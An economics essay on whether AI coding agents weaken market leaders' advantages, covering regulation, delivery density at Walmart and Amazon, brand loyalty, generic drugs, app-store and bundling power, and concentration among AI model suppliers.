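AI can also make it cheaper to meet regulatory requirements. Much compliance work consists of reading rules, writing policies, collecting evidence and filling in forms, which agents do well. In a 2025 survey by Moody's, about half of the risk and compliance professionals were using or testing AI, up from 30 percent two years earlier. Small firms may gain most, because they cannot afford specialists. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a study of 15 British technology start-ups whose efforts to comply were often misdirected. An agent that explained the rules might have saved them much of that work.

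Regulators still judge people as well as documents. Chorazak, Freas and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Charter Update*, advise would-be bankers that their directors and managers will have to show in interviews that they understand the business plan. An AI agent can write a convincing three-year plan, but a director who does not understand it may fail the interview.

Making applications cheaper to prepare can also lengthen the queue. The OCC received 40 applications for new banks in 18 months, compared with 48 in the 14 years from 2011 to 2024 (PYMNTS's *OCC Receives 40 New Bank Applications in 18 Months* (2026)), probably mainly because regulators had become more welcoming. PYMNTS's *OCC Charter Backlog Could Leave Late FinTech Applicants Behind* (2026) warns that a backlog and a staff shortage could make later approvals harder to get. If AI doubles the number of applications but the OCC has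 no more examiners, applicants will wait longer, much as extra code piled up in front of human reviewers. Regulators can use AI too. In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant, Elsa, to help them read and summarise documents.

Governments can lower these barriers faster than any technology can. Under its *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), the FDIC began in August 2026 to promise qualified applicants a provisional decision within 120 days and approval within a further 12 months. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that advises doctors, so more of these programs can reach the market without its review. Vendors that had already paid for clearance lost some of their protection as a result.

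Regulators can also limit the earnings of the firms they protect. Narayanan and Kapur cite their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar, who considers regulation the main reason railroads, electricity companies and telephone companies kept so little of the value they created. An electricity company may have no competitor in its area, but a regulator usually sets its prices.

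## Physical assets and logistics

AI agents could write routing and tracking software for a new parcel company in a few weeks. The company would still need vans, drivers, sorting centres and land near large cities, which take years and a lot of money to assemble. Even then, it would pay more per parcel than established carriers until it had many customers close together.

The cost of serving each customer falls as a firm serves more customers in the same area, which economists call an economy of density. An airline gains density by flying its existing routes more often. A cable company that spends $1 million laying fibre past 1,000 homes pays $10,000 per customer if 100 homes subscribe, and $2,500 if 400 do. Factories depend less on where their customers live, but they too have to spread the cost of buildings and machines over many units, as do the data centres that run AI.

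### The cost of a delivery route

Suppose a van and its driver cost $400 a day. If the van delivers 200 parcels, each one costs $2. A rival with 50 parcels for the same neighbourhoods pays $8 per parcel, because its driver spends most of the day driving between addresses.

In this example, the large carrier delivers 100 million parcels a year and the rival delivers 25 million. Each sends out 500,000 vans and spends $200 million. The table first adds $10 million a year for each carrier to write and maintain software, then sets that cost to zero.

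| Cost per parcel | Large carrier | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software costs $10 million a year | $2.10 | $8.40 | $6.30 |
| Software is free | $2.00 | $8.00 | $6.00 |
| Free software also makes routes 10% cheaper | $1.80 | $7.20 | $5.40 |
| Driverless vans cut a route to $160 | $0.80 | $3.20 | $2.40 |

Free software cuts the large carrier's cost advantage over its rival by only 30 cents a parcel, from $6.30 to $6.00. If the large carrier charges $3 a parcel, it earns $100 million a year before other costs, while a rival that matches its price loses $125 million. Driverless vans would help the rival far more than free software does, but it would still pay four times as much per parcel as the large carrier.

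The rival can avoid this by delivering in only a quarter of the territory. Its vans then make 200 stops each and its cost falls to $2. Regional carriers such as OnTrac compete this way in the United States. But the rival has to win as many customers in its area as the large carrier has there, and online shops often prefer one carrier that delivers everywhere.

Delivery is a large part of what online shops spend. *On the Entropy in Last-Mile Logistics* (2026) puts the last stage, from a local depot to the customer's door, at up to 53 percent of total supply-chain costs. A larger carrier can save money by adding an extra layer of hubs to its network. *Two-Echelon Delivery Vehicle Sharing and Repositioning in Hyperconnected Urban Logistic Networks* (2026) simulated city deliveries with and without this layer. The simpler network was slightly cheaper for a carrier with 0.1 percent of the market,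 but at 100 percent, the extra layer saved 16.8 percent and removed the need to hire expensive outside drivers.

### Walmart's stores

Walmart opened its first store in 1962 and spread outwards from Arkansas, almost always building near stores it already had. It did this because one truck can supply several stores if they are close together, as the economist Thomas Holmes explains in fedgazette's *Thomas J. Holmes on Wal-Mart's location strategy*.

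Walmart keeps its logistics costs secret, so Holmes (2008), in *The Diffusion of Wal-Mart and Economies of Density*, inferred the value of placing stores close together from what the company gave up to do it, since a new store takes some customers from older stores nearby. Holmes estimated these losses from sales data for 3,176 stores, then compared the actual order of openings from 1962 to 2005 with alternatives in which two stores swapped opening dates.

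1. Some swaps would have spread the stores out sooner. On average they would have raised operating profit by $3.8 million, but added 1,740 store-miles, meaning a mile between a store and its distribution centre for one year. Walmart did not choose them, so a store-mile must have been worth at least about $2,180 to it.
2. Other swaps would have packed the stores more tightly. They would have saved 1,201 store-miles and cost $4.8 million in profit. Walmart did not choose these either, so a store-mile was worth at most about $4,000.

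After allowing for the drawbacks of crowded locations, Holmes estimated that moving a Wal-Mart store opened after 1990 one mile closer to its distribution centre was worth $1,780 to $5,190 a year, or $178,000 to $519,000 for 100 miles. *The Diffusion of Wal-Mart and the Economies of Density*, the version published in 2011, narrowed the estimate to around $3,500 per mile.

A daily round trip of 200 miles at $1.20 a mile costs about $88,000 a year, so trucking explains at most half of the benefit. Holmes suspects that much of the rest comes from quick restocking. On September 11, 2001, for example, Walmart put more American flags on its shelves that same day. The estimate may also include savings in management and advertising, and the model leaves out competitors such as Kmart and Target. But a separate calculation, based on when Walmart found it worthwhile to open a distribution centre, gave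 about $3,100.

### Amazon's warehouses

Density can matter to online shops too, even though they can store goods anywhere. *Nexus Tax Laws and Economies of Density in E-Commerce* (Houde, Newberry and Seim, 2023) applies a method like Holmes's to Amazon's American warehouses from 1999 to 2018. Amazon did not have to collect sales tax in a state until it had a building there, which gave it a reason to stay away from its customers. The tax savings it gave up by moving closer help to show what shorter distances were worth.

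The average distance from customers to the nearest group of warehouses fell from 308 miles to 67. The table shows the estimated cost of fulfilling an average order.

| | 2000 | 2012 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | 5 | 31 | 128 |
| Shipping | $1.99 | $1.03 | $0.29 |
| Labour | $0.55 | $0.43 | $0.51 |
| Rent and congestion | $0.17 | $0.14 | $0.30 |
| Total | $2.71 | $1.60 | $1.11 |

Amazon also built its own centres to sort parcels by destination, which carriers such as UPS had done for it. Without those centres, an order in 2018 would have cost $1.23. Houde and colleagues warn that true costs are higher than these estimates, since the method captures only costs that vary with location. The downward trend in the estimates is more reliable than their level.

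A newcomer could not match these costs by building the same warehouses. Houde and colleagues estimate that a network of more than 30 warehouses becomes worthwhile at about 500 million orders a year, and one of more than 90 at about 3 billion. With fewer orders, the rent on half-empty buildings outweighs the savings on shipping.

### Software that leaders write for themselves

Walmart and Amazon also needed software to run these networks. Firms, mostly large ones, spend about $240 billion a year on software they write or commission for their own use, according to Bessen's *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (2023). Walmart's systems track more than 100,000 items per store and adjust stock as demand changes.

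Older chains kept costs down by selling the same goods everywhere. Bessen argues that software let Walmart keep a chain's low costs while offering the selection of a local shop, because store managers could respond to local demand and headquarters could share what each store learned. Walmart overtook Sears and Kmart in the 1990s, and its market share rose from 9 percent in 1987 to about 30 percent around 2000. The waste management industry, which also depends on routes, raised its software investment by 75 percent between 2015 and 2019, according to the Progressive Policy Institute (2021).

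Bessen measures how secure leaders are by the chance that one of an industry's four largest firms will drop out of the top four within four years. That chance has fallen by more than half since the late 1990s. Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021), in *Declining Industrial Disruption*, compared leaders with the next tier of firms to find the cause. The gaps in mergers, research spending and lobbying did not change at the same time as the decline, but the gap in in-house software grew enormously. Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, attributes most of the rise in American industry concentration to such software, using statistical methods meant to separate causation from correlation.

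*Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in census data on about 5,000 firms. In its model, a firm with many sites uses information technology to copy the methods of its best site to the others, so a chain of 1,000 shops gains more than a single shop. The measured effect on concentration is modest, though. When an industry raised its technology spending relative to its size by 1 percent, the sales share of its four largest firms rose by about 0.01 percent.

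Leaders that keep their positions do not necessarily charge high prices. Bessen and colleagues found that higher markups were associated with more turnover among leaders. They argue that markups reflect competition on price, while in-house software mostly improves a leader's products and service. Customers may stay with Walmart because its prices are low and it has what they want.

### Agents for leaders and agents for rivals

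Software that improves delivery is worth more to a firm with more parcels. Suppose a forecasting system costs $5 million a year and saves 10 cents a parcel. The large carrier in the earlier example would save $10 million and build it, while the rival would save only $2.5 million and would not. If agents cut the cost to $50,000 a year, both would build it. Some projects would still pay off only for the large carrier, but they would be ones that save less than a fifth of a cent per parcel, instead of less than 20 cents. Cheaper software therefore shrinks the part of the leaders' advantage that came from being able to afford it.

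Bessen thinks these systems are hard to imitate because they combine code with hardware, data and ways of organising work. Agents supply only the code, so a small grocer with Walmart's forecasting program would still lack Walmart's sales records and the trucks to act on the forecast.

Market leaders are using AI too. In 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said its coding assistant had saved 4,500 developer-years of work on software upgrades, though Amazon also sells the assistant. In 2025 Amazon introduced an AI model to direct its million warehouse robots and expected it to cut their travel time by 10 percent. A firm with 100 robots could use the same model and gain very little.

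Smaller merchants mostly get AI tools from software providers such as Shopify, whose merchants sold $292 billion of goods in 2024. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments with millions of users on an international shopping site. Adding generative AI raised sales by up to 16.3 percent in some parts of the site and had no detectable effect in others, depending on how much it improved on existing practice. Merchants with poor product descriptions and customer service should therefore gain the most, but better descriptions don't lower their delivery costs.

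Shopify also tried to supply delivery. It bought the logistics company Deliverr for $2.1 billion in 2022. A year later, it sold most of its logistics business to Flexport, a freight company, in exchange for a 13 percent stake in the company. Shopify kept its software business, whose costs do not depend on how close together its merchants' customers live.

Logistics firms that own no trucks or warehouses are more exposed to cheap code. Freight brokers match shippers with truckers, using mostly software and contacts. Investors valued Convoy, a start-up that automated this work, at $3.8 billion in 2022, and it closed the following year during a slump in freight. C.H. Robinson, a much larger broker, said in 2025 that it was handling over 40 percent more shipments per employee than in 2022, partly because of AI agents. Cheap code makes it easier for newcomers to copy Convoy's program and for C.H.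 Robinson to do without a specialist like Convoy.

The evidence on concentration is mixed. Firooz and colleagues found no link between AI hiring and concentration after 2019, but there was one in 2010–2018, as Bessen's account would predict. In Firooz and colleagues' model, concentration eventually starts to fall once about 15 percent of firms use AI, and a US survey put the share at about 18 percent in the winter of 2025–26. Both results cover industries of every kind. No comparable study looks at logistics alone since coding agents arrived, and a model in which firms become more productive by paying for AI does not capture the cost of a half-empty van.

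### Renting a network or building another

A small merchant doesn't need its own vans if it can rent space in someone else's. Most Indian online shops outsource the last stage of delivery, according to *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025). Bessen hopes that leading firms will open their internal systems to others for a fee, as Amazon did when it began renting out its computers.

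Amazon now sells its logistics to other businesses. It opened its parcel service, Amazon Shipping, to all businesses in 2026 and is charging fewer extra fees to win customers from UPS and FedEx (Garland, 2026, *Amazon Shipping looks to snag FedEx, UPS customers with low pricing*). It offers a similar service for loads too small to fill a truck (FleetOwner, 2026, *Amazon launches expanded LTL freight service for all businesses*). According to Amazon, hundreds of thousands of merchants that use its warehouses can also offer its fast Prime delivery on their own websites.

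When Amazon rents out its delivery network, it helps merchants compete with its own shop but also strengthens the network. Suppose a merchant pays Amazon $4 a parcel instead of the $8 it would pay on its own, and Amazon adds 40 of these parcels to a van that already makes 200 stops. If the van still costs $400 a day, Amazon's average cost per delivery falls from $2 to $1.67. Competition from UPS, FedEx and the postal service limits what Amazon can charge. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in a 2023 lawsuit that Amazon effectively forces marketplace sellers to use its warehouses if they want the Prime label. Amazon denies this.

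Amazon shows that a rich company can build a rival delivery network. For most of its history it relied on UPS, FedEx and the postal service to deliver its parcels. It began sorting them itself in 2014, and by 2022 it delivered more parcels to American homes than UPS. Garland (2026) reports in *Amazon projects reduced reliance on USPS, UPS for delivery* a preliminary internal forecast that Amazon will deliver more than 86 percent of its own packages next year. But Amazon already had enough orders to fill its vans, and few other entrants do.

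When a customer that large leaves, its old carriers have fewer deliveries on each route. If 60 of the 200 stops on a route were for Amazon, losing them would raise the cost of each remaining parcel from $2 to $2.86. UPS announced in January 2025 that it would cut its Amazon volume by more than half by the second half of 2026, because the parcels earned it little, and it has closed many buildings as a result.

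Robots might let rivals catch up inside the warehouse. Walmart bought its automation from Symbotic, which also sells to other retailers, so a rival with enough money and volume can buy the same machines. *A Brief Primer on Walmart's Distribution Network* (ontheseams blog) reports that the machines roughly doubled the efficiency of Walmart's regional centres, and that Walmart said in 2024 that automation handled half of its volume. Developing such machines is harder. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by the following February, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). Amazon says it will reuse the underlying technology.

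Drones could weaken economies of density on the delivery route. A van saves money when neighbours order on the same day, but a drone that carries one order at a time has to make a separate trip for each. A small company with a launch site near its customers might therefore pay about as much per delivery as a large one. Amazon plans to offer drone delivery in nearly 500 American cities and towns by the end of 2026, six times as many as in August (Greenawalt, 2026, *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*). Walmart rents drone delivery from Wing, which is owned by Google's parent company. Small shops could do the same, but they would still need a site close to their customers and stock ready to send within minutes.

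## Brand, trust and access to customers

A software vendor with a perfect clone of a leading product still has to win customers, who may doubt that the clone works, never hear of it, or already have a rival product on their computers. Similarly, a small shop that rents drone delivery still needs customers who will order from a name they don't know.

### Why buyers pay for a name

*The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016) distinguishes qualities that buyers can check before a purchase, such as a program's features, from those they learn only by using the product. Some qualities stay hidden even after use. Customers of a backup service, for example, learn whether it works only if a disk fails. A familiar brand reassures buyers about hidden qualities because its owner would lose future sales by disappointing them.

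Suppose careful service costs a vendor $80 per customer a year, and that cutting corners would save $30 in the first year, after which customers would notice and leave. The vendor discounts future profits at 10 percent a year.

- At a price of $100, the vendor earns $20 a year. The profits it would lose are worth $200 today, so it has no reason to cut corners.
- At a price of $81, it earns $1 a year. It would lose only $10, so cutting corners pays.

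The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a price well above cost makes a promise of quality believable. Buyers therefore have some reason to distrust a clone that is almost free. Cheap code may add to the distrust, because a developer who generated a program in a weekend can abandon it and start again under another name, while one who spent two years on it would want to protect that investment.

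Buyers may also pay for brand names out of habit or ignorance. Medicines are a good test, because cheap copies are legal once a drug's patents expire.

### What happens when generic drugs arrive

A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original brand, and its price depends heavily on how many companies sell it. The FDA compared generic prices with the brand's price before competition, using the prices manufacturers receive. *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, used what Medicare's drug plans paid, which also covers the margins of wholesalers and pharmacies. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the two sets of estimates.

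| Sellers of the generic | Price below the brand's earlier price | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | FDA |
| About 3 | 20% | ASPE |
| 4 | 79% | FDA |
| 6 or more | Over 95% | FDA |
| 10 or more | 70–80% | ASPE |

Small markets attract few sellers even though copying is legal. Sixty percent of the drugs that ASPE studied had fewer than 5,000 Medicare users a month. These drugs had about three sellers each, compared with close to ten for drugs with at least 15,000 users.

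*Generic competition and price developments in the USA, Germany and Switzerland (2007–2023)* (Hediger, Locher and Vokinger, 2025) followed 530 active ingredients in the United States. On average, generics took half of the volume when there was one generic competitor and 90 percent when there were five. But the original brands' American list prices rose slightly. A brand can therefore lose most of its customers and still have market power over those who stay. In Germany and Switzerland, where the authorities negotiate drug prices, the originals became cheaper. The study did not observe confidential rebates, so the prices American insurers actually paid may have fallen.

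In South Korea, 48 original drugs still held an average of 70.6 percent of their markets by value five years after generics arrived, according to *A Five-Year Analysis of Market Share and Sales Growth for Original Drugs*. Korean rules have allowed similar maximum prices for originals and generics, so patients probably saved little by switching.

American patients save money on generic drugs without having to judge the copies themselves. The FDA checks that a generic is equivalent, insurers charge less for it, and pharmacists usually supply it unless the doctor objects. Software buyers have no such help. A SOC 2 report covers a vendor's controls, but not whether a clone of Photoshop will open the buyer's old files correctly.

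### What pharmacists buy for themselves

In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, which had the same dose and active ingredient. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) asked whether people who know more about such products still pay extra for the brand. They matched American households' purchases from 2004 to 2011 with a survey of the shoppers' occupations and knowledge. They compared shoppers at the same chain, in the same area and quarter, adjusting for income and other differences.

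| Share of purchases that were store brands | Average shopper | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Headache remedies | 74% | 91% (pharmacists) |
| Salt, sugar and baking soda | 60% | 77% (chefs) |

Shoppers who could name the active ingredient of every headache remedy in the survey were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than those who could name none. Being a pharmacist or doctor cut the chance of buying the national brand by about a quarter across 50 kinds of health product, while being a chef cut it by only 2 percent across 241 kinds of food and drink.

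Bronnenberg and colleagues conclude that ignorance explains much of the price premium for health brands but little of it for most food. They estimate that if everyone shopped for headache remedies like a pharmacist or doctor, and prices stayed the same, the national brands would lose half of their variable profits. Their method assumes that experts and other people would benefit equally from the brand. This would be wrong if, for example, Bayer aspirin works better for people who believe in it.

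### How long brands last

Bronnenberg, Dhar and Dubé (2009), in *Brand History, Geography, and the Persistence of Brand Shares*, studied packaged goods in the 50 largest US cities. They could identify the home city of 49 leading brands, many from the late 1800s. Their main result, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why is Heinz Ketchup still so popular in Pittsburgh?* (2009), is that a brand's share near its home city is on average 12 percentage points above its national average of 22 percent. Heinz began selling ketchup in Pittsburgh in 1876 and still does better there than elsewhere.

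For six kinds of product, the researchers also knew when each brand had entered each city. The brand that came first usually still had the larger share and the better reputation for quality. They treat the timing as accidental because companies then could not launch nationwide at once. Factory locations and relationships with retailers explained little of the pattern.

*The evolution of brand preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2012) separates brand loyalty from local conditions by comparing the purchases of people who moved between states with those of people who had always lived in the old or new state. About 60 percent of the gap between the two states' buying habits disappeared almost as soon as people moved. The other 40 percent took more than 20 years to shrink by half. Loyalty lasts, but local shops' stock, prices and promotions explained more of the gap.

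Brands outside food seem less secure, and software changes faster than food products do. The marketing researcher Peter Golder checked 100 kinds of product and found that only 23 percent of the 1923 leaders still led in 1997. A smaller survey in the business press had found that 20 of 25 leading brands of 1923 still led in 1983.

A bad release can damage a software brand quickly. Sonos, which makes wireless speakers, replaced its app in May 2024 with one that lacked familiar features and often failed. Its sales suffered, and its chief executive left the following January. CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with a faulty update that July, yet it kept about 97 percent of its subscription business. Leaving CrowdStrike meant replacing its program on every machine, which is harder than choosing another brand of speaker.

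### More products for the same attention

Even a trustworthy newcomer has to get noticed. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) models software markets as a competition for a fixed total of attention, A. If B builders offer equally good products, each gets attention A/(B + z), where z is the pull of everything else, including older products and the option of using nothing new. As in the free-entry model, builders enter until each only breaks even.

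In Catovic's example, A is 10,000 and z is 100. Each unit of attention earns $1, and a product costs $1 to build. In the last row, the cost of building a product also falls tenfold.

| Builders | Attention per builder | Attention left for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 9% |
| 9,900 (entry stops) | 1 | 1% |
| 99,900 (entry stops if building costs $0.10) | 0.1 | 0.1% |

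One objection is that AI assistants could examine products on people's behalf and so expand total attention. Catovic replies that the extra attention would attract more builders until each was only breaking even again. This follows from free entry, but builders with lower costs also need less attention to break even, and users may gain from the wider choice.

The simple version also implies that new products take nearly all attention away from older ones, but Demirer and colleagues found that total use of new apps has stayed flat. Catovic therefore adds reinforcement, meaning that products attract more users because they are already popular. If its strength is 0.6, a product with 1,000 times as many users as an equally good rival attracts about 63 times as many new users.

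With a reinforcement strength of 0.6, the model gives the top 1 percent of publishers in Apple's App Store 68.7 percent of downloads, close to the real figure of about 70 percent. Without reinforcement, they would get 9.2 percent. Catovic chose 0.6 because it fits the data, so the match is not independent evidence, but the comparison suggests that differences in quality alone cannot explain why a few apps dominate.

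### New books on Amazon

Books are a useful comparison because AI has made them much cheaper to produce and readers lose nothing by trying a new author. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, counted new English-language ebooks on Amazon. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. The researchers also ran an AI detector on extracts from about 48,000 books and found almost no AI text in those released before 2023, but some in more than 60 percent of those released during 2025.

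Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how much people read the books by counting ratings for a random sample of more than 330,000, adjusting for each book's age. Average use fell after 2022. Books with AI text received about 61 percent fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Most of this gap arose because inexperienced and less successful authors were more likely to use AI, and the gap narrowed as the models improved.

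Reimers and Waldfogel found no clear change in use among the top 200 new books in each category and month, which suggests the most-read books were no better than before. Books below that rank became more popular because releases had tripled and so included more moderately good books. The AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7 percent in 2025. In a first version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel had estimated an eventual gain of 25 to 50 percent.

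Authors who had published before the AI boom released more books, so the newcomers did not drive them out. By contrast, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that artists on the website Pixiv cut their uploads most when they drew characters that attracted many AI images. Readers often look for an author by name, which may protect established writers better than an image site protects its artists.

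### App stores and search defaults

A software company can reach customers more easily if it controls what they see first. On iPhones, most apps reach users through Apple's App Store, and Apple takes 15 to 30 percent of most digital sales there. Developers owe the same commission even if their code cost nothing to write. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere.

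Google paid other companies $26.3 billion in 2021 to make its search engine the default on their phones and browsers. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had used such deals to illegally maintain a monopoly, and in 2025 he banned exclusive contracts but allowed payments.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) tested why people stay with Google. When they made Google users choose a search engine, the share of Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points. But when they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. They also changed other participants' default to Bing, and many never changed it back. Evidently, people who haven't tried the alternative choose Google because of its name, and most don't try the alternative because Google is their default.

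### Teams and Slack

Slack launched its workplace chat service in 2013. Microsoft released a rival, Teams, in 2017 and included it in its Office subscriptions at no extra charge. By November 2019 Teams had 20 million daily users, while Slack had reported 12 million that autumn.

Suppose an employer that already pays for Office values Slack at $9 per employee a month and Teams at $6. It will choose Slack only if Slack costs at most $3 more than Teams, so if Office includes Teams at no extra charge, Slack can charge at most $3.

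| How Microsoft sells Teams | What the employer saves by refusing Teams | Highest price for Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, for $4 | $4 | $7 |
| Included in Office | $0 | $3 |
| Included, but Office costs $2 less without it | $2 | $5 |

Slack is the better product in all three cases. When Office includes Teams, Slack can charge only for the difference in quality, even if Microsoft recovers the cost of Teams through a higher Office price. A start-up with a perfect free copy of Slack could match a price of zero, but it would still have to persuade the employer to approve, install and support another program.

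Slack complained to the European Commission in July 2020, and the Commission opened a formal investigation three years later. Microsoft began selling Office without Teams in Europe in October 2023. The Commission found this insufficient, and in September 2025 it made a broader set of promises legally binding:

- Microsoft must offer Office packages without Teams for €1 to €8 less per user a month, depending on the package.
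- Rivals of Teams must be able to work with certain Microsoft products.
- Customers must be able to take their Teams messages to a competitor.

The promises last seven years, except those on interoperability with rivals and data portability, which last ten. Microsoft paid no fine, and the Commission did not rule on whether the company had broken the law.

Bundling doesn't explain all of Teams' success. Companies also needed video meetings during the pandemic, and Slack's revenue still grew by 43 percent in its last full year before Salesforce bought it in 2021. The remedy came eight years after Teams launched. Coding agents could make such delays matter more, because large vendors can now copy a popular product much sooner.

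### How AI assistants choose brands

If people let AI assistants compare products for them, brands might lose some of their advantage. An assistant can read the label on a box of aspirin as a pharmacist would. It can also try two programs on the buyer's own files and check qualities that people used to discover only after paying, but it cannot test whether a vendor will still fix its product in five years.

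In shopping experiments, AI agents reacted much more strongly than people to differences in ratings and price. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that better ratings shifted people's choices by 5 percentage points and price shifted them by 9.4, while the effects on agents reached more than 90 points. When products had equal ratings, agents often chose almost entirely on price. This behavior would make it hard for a brand to charge more for a product that its rivals match.

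Agents also respond to a shop's prices, labels and badges. In one set of tests in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), doubling a product's price cut its odds of selection by 78 percent, and a sponsored label cut them by 23 percent. An "Overall Pick" badge multiplied the odds by nearly seven. When the researchers told the agent to put price first and ignore position on the page, the badge raised the odds by only about a third. A marketplace that awards such badges could therefore steer agents whose users give no instructions.

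Assistants may also prefer brands they encountered in training. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) distinguishes a bias towards brands with large market shares from a bias towards recognised brands when product descriptions are equally good. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested the second bias with sets of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones, that differed only in name. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, whereas random choice would have picked it in a tenth of them. Choosing a known name when all else is equal is sensible, so this result does not show that models would recommend a famous brand over a better product.

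AI recommendations do not always favour market leaders. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) found that models that had to name a brand in a category gave their usual answer, mostly a market leader, 89 percent of the time. When they first listed recommendations and then picked one, they chose that brand only 31 percent of the time, about as often as a random draw from the list would. They tended to agree on smaller specialists instead, such as KIND rather than Doritos for snacks and Stumptown rather than Starbucks for coffee. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 percent of answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models named it in 15 percent. However, AI companies' models did not favour their makers' other products.

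A specialist that models already recognize may therefore gain from AI assistants, while a newcomer may not be recommended at all. Rewording the question may not change this, because the three assistants tested in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) gave very similar recommendations whoever asked and however they phrased the request. A start-up that clones a well-known program would first need enough reviews and public discussion for assistants to find it, or customers who tell their assistants to try unfamiliar products.

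## The market power of AI suppliers

A company that writes its software with coding agents needs fewer programmers, but it has to buy the agents from a supplier. If rivals can copy any program for the price of the AI that writes it, the companies that set that price might collect much of what software vendors used to earn. Three American companies receive most of what businesses spend on AI models. The shares below come from *2026* (2026), a yearly report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, and cover spending through APIs, the interfaces that companies' programs use to call a model.

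| Supplier | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| HHI of these three | 2,770 | 4,067 |

American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, and other measures show a less lopsided market. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian 2026) uses payments by American customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company. In October 2026, 44.8 percent of them paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall 2026) reports a survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for building agents. A third chose OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic. The leader changes with the measure, but the same three companies keep appearing.

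The cost of research helps to explain why there are so few leading AI companies. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The company spent $2.4 billion on computing for answering customers' requests and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spend about $122 billion a year with the leading AI companies, and research on Anthropic's scale costs about $19 billion a year. In the free-entry model, a market with those figures can support two or three firms. A market ten times as large could support eight, unless the leaders spent the extra revenue on more research, as Sutton's theory predicts.

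### Refusing to supply competitors

Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its models "to build a competing product or service". Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) warns that such terms let AI suppliers cut off any customer whose market they want to enter. The Google and OpenAI terms it quotes forbid only developing competing models. Anthropic sells a coding agent and tools for legal and financial work, so its rule could, on a literal reading, cover many of its customers.

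Anthropic has cut off at least three companies.

- **Windsurf, spring 2025.** Windsurf made a coding app that relied on Anthropic's Claude models, and OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic withdrew most of its direct access at a few days' notice. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and added that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to supply lasting customers. Brookings points out that Anthropic was also selling its own new coding agent, Claude Code, to the same buyers. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Anthropic restored access after another start-up bought Windsurf.
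- **OpenAI, August 2025.** Anthropic said that OpenAI had broken its terms by using Claude while preparing GPT-5. OpenAI replied that companies in the industry routinely test one another's models, and that its own remained available to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons.
- **xAI, January 2026.** Engineers at Elon Musk's AI company had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. One of xAI's founders told staff that Anthropic was applying the same policy to all its main competitors, and that the loss would slow them down but push them to build their own tools.

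OpenAI and xAI had models of their own to fall back on. Windsurf's case should worry app makers more, because its product depended on somebody else's model. Even Windsurf could send its users to Google's Gemini, however, and Brookings argues that refusing to supply a rival works only if the rival has nowhere else to go. The danger grows if all three leading suppliers want the same market and together refuse to supply their rivals in it.

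### Why prices might fall to cost

Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to leave AI suppliers little profit on the models themselves. Their argument starts from Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost. Suppose it costs each of two suppliers 20 cents to process a million tokens (the units of text they bill for). If their models are interchangeable, both charge 20 cents and have nothing left over to pay for research. But if customers think one model is worth 30 cents more per million tokens than the other, its owner can charge up to 50 cents.

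Narayanan and Kapur argue that AI models fit this theory unusually well:

- Several companies sell models of similar quality, and customers can compare them on hundreds of public tests.
- The suppliers have similar costs, because research methods spread quickly.
- Anyone can buy from any supplier, whereas a railway often had a local monopoly.
- Suppliers can change prices freely, and weaker but cheaper models would undercut any agreement to keep them high.
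- Programs called routers let a customer change models with little work.

OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* supports much of this. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. Eight developers now offer the best model at some price, up from two three years ago, and a developer usually keeps its place for only a few months.

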